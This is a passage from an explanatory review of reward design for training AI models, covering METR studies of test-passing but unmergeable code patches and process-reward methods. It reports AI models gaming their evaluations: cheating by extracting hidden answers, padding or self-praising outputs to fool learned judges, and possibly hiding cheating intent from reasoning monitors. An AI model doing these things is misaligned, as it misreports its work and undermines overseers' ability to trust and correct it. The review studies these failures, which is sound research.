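The model always earns more reward for admitting a fault than for hiding it, and more still for repairing it. With a large search over many candidate proofs, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human scored 90. Experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's accuracy. They show that a learned judge of reasoning can support very strong work, but Shao and colleagues had no version of the model trained on another reward for comparison.

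### Patches that pass the tests

Software tests check what code does but rarely measure how well it is written. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, has compared test results with the judgement of people who read the code. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the developers' hidden tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points).

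METR staff then reviewed 15 of its patches (proposed changes to the code). None was ready to merge into the project. The four that had passed the tests still needed an estimated 26 minutes of work on average.

| Problem | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
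| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was correlated with having a working main function, as it should be, but only weakly with anything else. The last column contains only four patches, so this is weak evidence.

In a larger study from March 2026, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 patches written by five AI models. The patches addressed 95 problems in three projects, taken from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark used for FrogNano. All but 31 of the AI patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and they didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

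The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches, so a rejection doesn't always mean a patch is bad. METR adjusted for this by dividing every acceptance rate by 0.68. After the adjustment, the models' acceptance rate was still 24.2 percentage points lower than their test pass rate (standard error 2.7). Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

Some of the rejected patches were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the problem. The second group points to a different fault, because the tests mismeasured what they were meant to measure. *CodeMidas* (2026) cites other research that found incorrect patches that passed SWE-bench tests. More thorough tests could catch such patches, but adding tests won't make code readable.

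METR cautions that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers revise their work after review, and that better instructions might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better. Both studies also observed finished models. The defects are what one would expect from training on tests alone, but they could also come from the code the models had read, their instructions, or a lack of information about what each project required.

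### Training on quality as well as tests

*Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by the Chinese company Xiaomi, which trained a coding agent with 310 billion parameters twice, rewarding it once on tests alone and once on tests plus a quality ranking. The agent makes 16 attempts at each task. A second agent, the grader, reads them side by side, runs checks where necessary and ranks the patches that passed the tests. It considers whether the approach suits the problem, whether the change is precise and as small as possible, whether it has side effects and whether it follows the project's conventions.

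The ranking gives each passing patch a factor $f$ between 0 and 1. If $\bar R$ is the share of attempts that passed and $\bar f$ is the average factor among them, a passing patch gets the weight

$$(1-\bar R)\,\frac{f}{\bar f}.$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts pass.

| Attempt | Factor | Weight, tests alone | Weight, tests and quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two focused fixes | 1.0 each | 0.75 each | 1.00 each |
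| Fix with needless changes | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Fix with major defects | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Twelve failures | – | −0.25 each | −0.25 each |

Even the messiest patch that works gets a positive weight, so the agent never does better by writing a clean patch that fails. Dividing by $\bar f$ keeps the total for passing patches at 3.00, which balances the −3.00 for failures. When Dong and colleagues lowered the weights without this correction, the agent's runs grew rapidly longer and its test results became unstable.

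Late in training, the full method achieved higher pass rates than training on tests alone on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, and its agent used fewer turns and tokens on both benchmarks. So in this case, improving quality didn't reduce success. Dong and colleagues also used a rubric to compare the two agents' passing solutions blind. METR's method of asking maintainers would be a stronger test, because an agent trained to score well with a grader may do well on any rubric that resembles the grader's.

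The method discards every task on which all 16 attempts pass, so the agent learns nothing about quality from the tasks it always solves, which are the ones people might trust it with most.

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends a similar design: where possible, bonuses for secondary goals such as the quality of reasoning should be given only when the task succeeds. The tests also need checking, because adding a quality bonus to a faulty test would only reward good-looking solutions to the wrong problem. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) finds that removing tasks with unclear instructions, or with tests that don't match the instructions, makes test rewards more reliable without lowering performance on a standard benchmark.

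### One model, three time horizons

The way a model reaches a result can also change what the result means. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

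| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range that METR considers reliable |

The same runs give estimates that differ by a factor of more than 20. An outcome reward based only on the final score would have used the last row. METR usually uses the first row, which may be too strict, since a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving out the runs in which the model cheated removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, so the resulting estimate is not very informative. METR considers none of the three numbers robust.

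GPT-5.6 Sol is another finished model, so its cheating does not prove that outcome rewards taught it to cheat. METR believes that the wording of the prompts and tasks also affects how often a model cheats.

### The case against process rewards

The most serious objection is that models learn to fool the judge. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a model that attempted the given problem and then added another problem that was already solved. The judge looked at the whole response and gave it full marks. In a different set-up, the steps' average score made up 40% of the reward, and the model learned to pad its solutions. If four of five steps are right, for example, the average is 0.8, and adding 15 trivial steps raises it to 0.95 without fixing the mistake.

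*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a model that learned to repeat the same criticism many times, which raised its process reward while its outcome reward fell. A model in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) praised itself in its output. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a reward for good behaviour was about 0.50 while the share of correct answers on unseen questions dropped from 26.8% to 19.9%.

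The usual response is to make part of the reward independent of the judge. *Qwen-AgentWorld* bases a fraction of the reward on fixed rules that flattery can't influence, and the Xiaomi agent has to pass the tests before the grader's assessment counts. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) goes further and replaces the learned judge with programs that check each step against a declared specification. Such checks are hard to influence with flattery, but they cover only what someone has managed to specify.

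Rewarding steps may not be the cause of the collapse, since in *ScalePRM*'s experiments training against a learned judge of outcomes also collapsed, though later. The problem seems to be using a neural network as the judge, which outcome rewards avoid only where a program can check the answer. Patching each exploit as it appears is a poor substitute for a sound judge, because a designer can easily overfit the reward to one training run, as many participants in Booth's study did.

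The labor and computation needed to reward the process are a more practical problem. In Uesato's experiment, an outcome label took at most four tokens per question, while a full human solution took hundreds. Later methods have reduced both. Shao and colleagues ran many copies of their verifier on each new proof and checked the reported faults, which replaced human labels altogether in the last two rounds. Mang and colleagues needed one call to Gemini per problem to write a rubric, whereas scoring every step directly would have taken about 200 calls. Judging code is still slow. Dong and colleagues' first grader took about 2,000 seconds for each group of attempts, and the one they trained still takes about 600.

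A judge may also penalise a good method that nobody foresaw. To avoid this, DeepSeek-AI left its model's reasoning unconstrained. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed judge may undervalue new but valid arguments as the model improves. They wrote their rubrics to accept any valid approach, while Shao and colleagues kept retraining their verifier on the model's newest proofs. Neither measure can guarantee that the judge will correctly assess a truly new idea.

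Uesato and colleagues suggest using outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists, and process feedback elsewhere. Their example of the first case is the layout of computer chips. A program can measure power use and area, while judging each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge. By the same rule, tests are enough for a script that someone will run once and delete, but not for code that other people have to maintain.

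Process rewards have an advantage when an agent could influence how people rate it. An assistant rewarded for satisfied users, for example, might steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action when the assistant takes it, a later change in their preferences does not increase the reward for that action. Uesato and colleagues argue for this advantage but could not test it with their school mathematics problems.

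Rewarding the reasoning itself is risky, however. Developers read a model's reasoning to find out whether it intends to cheat, and a model penalised for suspicious reasoning may learn to hide the intention and cheat anyway. For this reason, METR views it favourably that OpenAI doesn't train against its models' private reasoning. A developer can avoid much of the problem by rewarding the quality of the finished proof or patch instead of the private reasoning. This works when the finished product contains everything the judge needs to see, as a proof does, but a patch may not reveal that the agent copied the answer from a hidden file.
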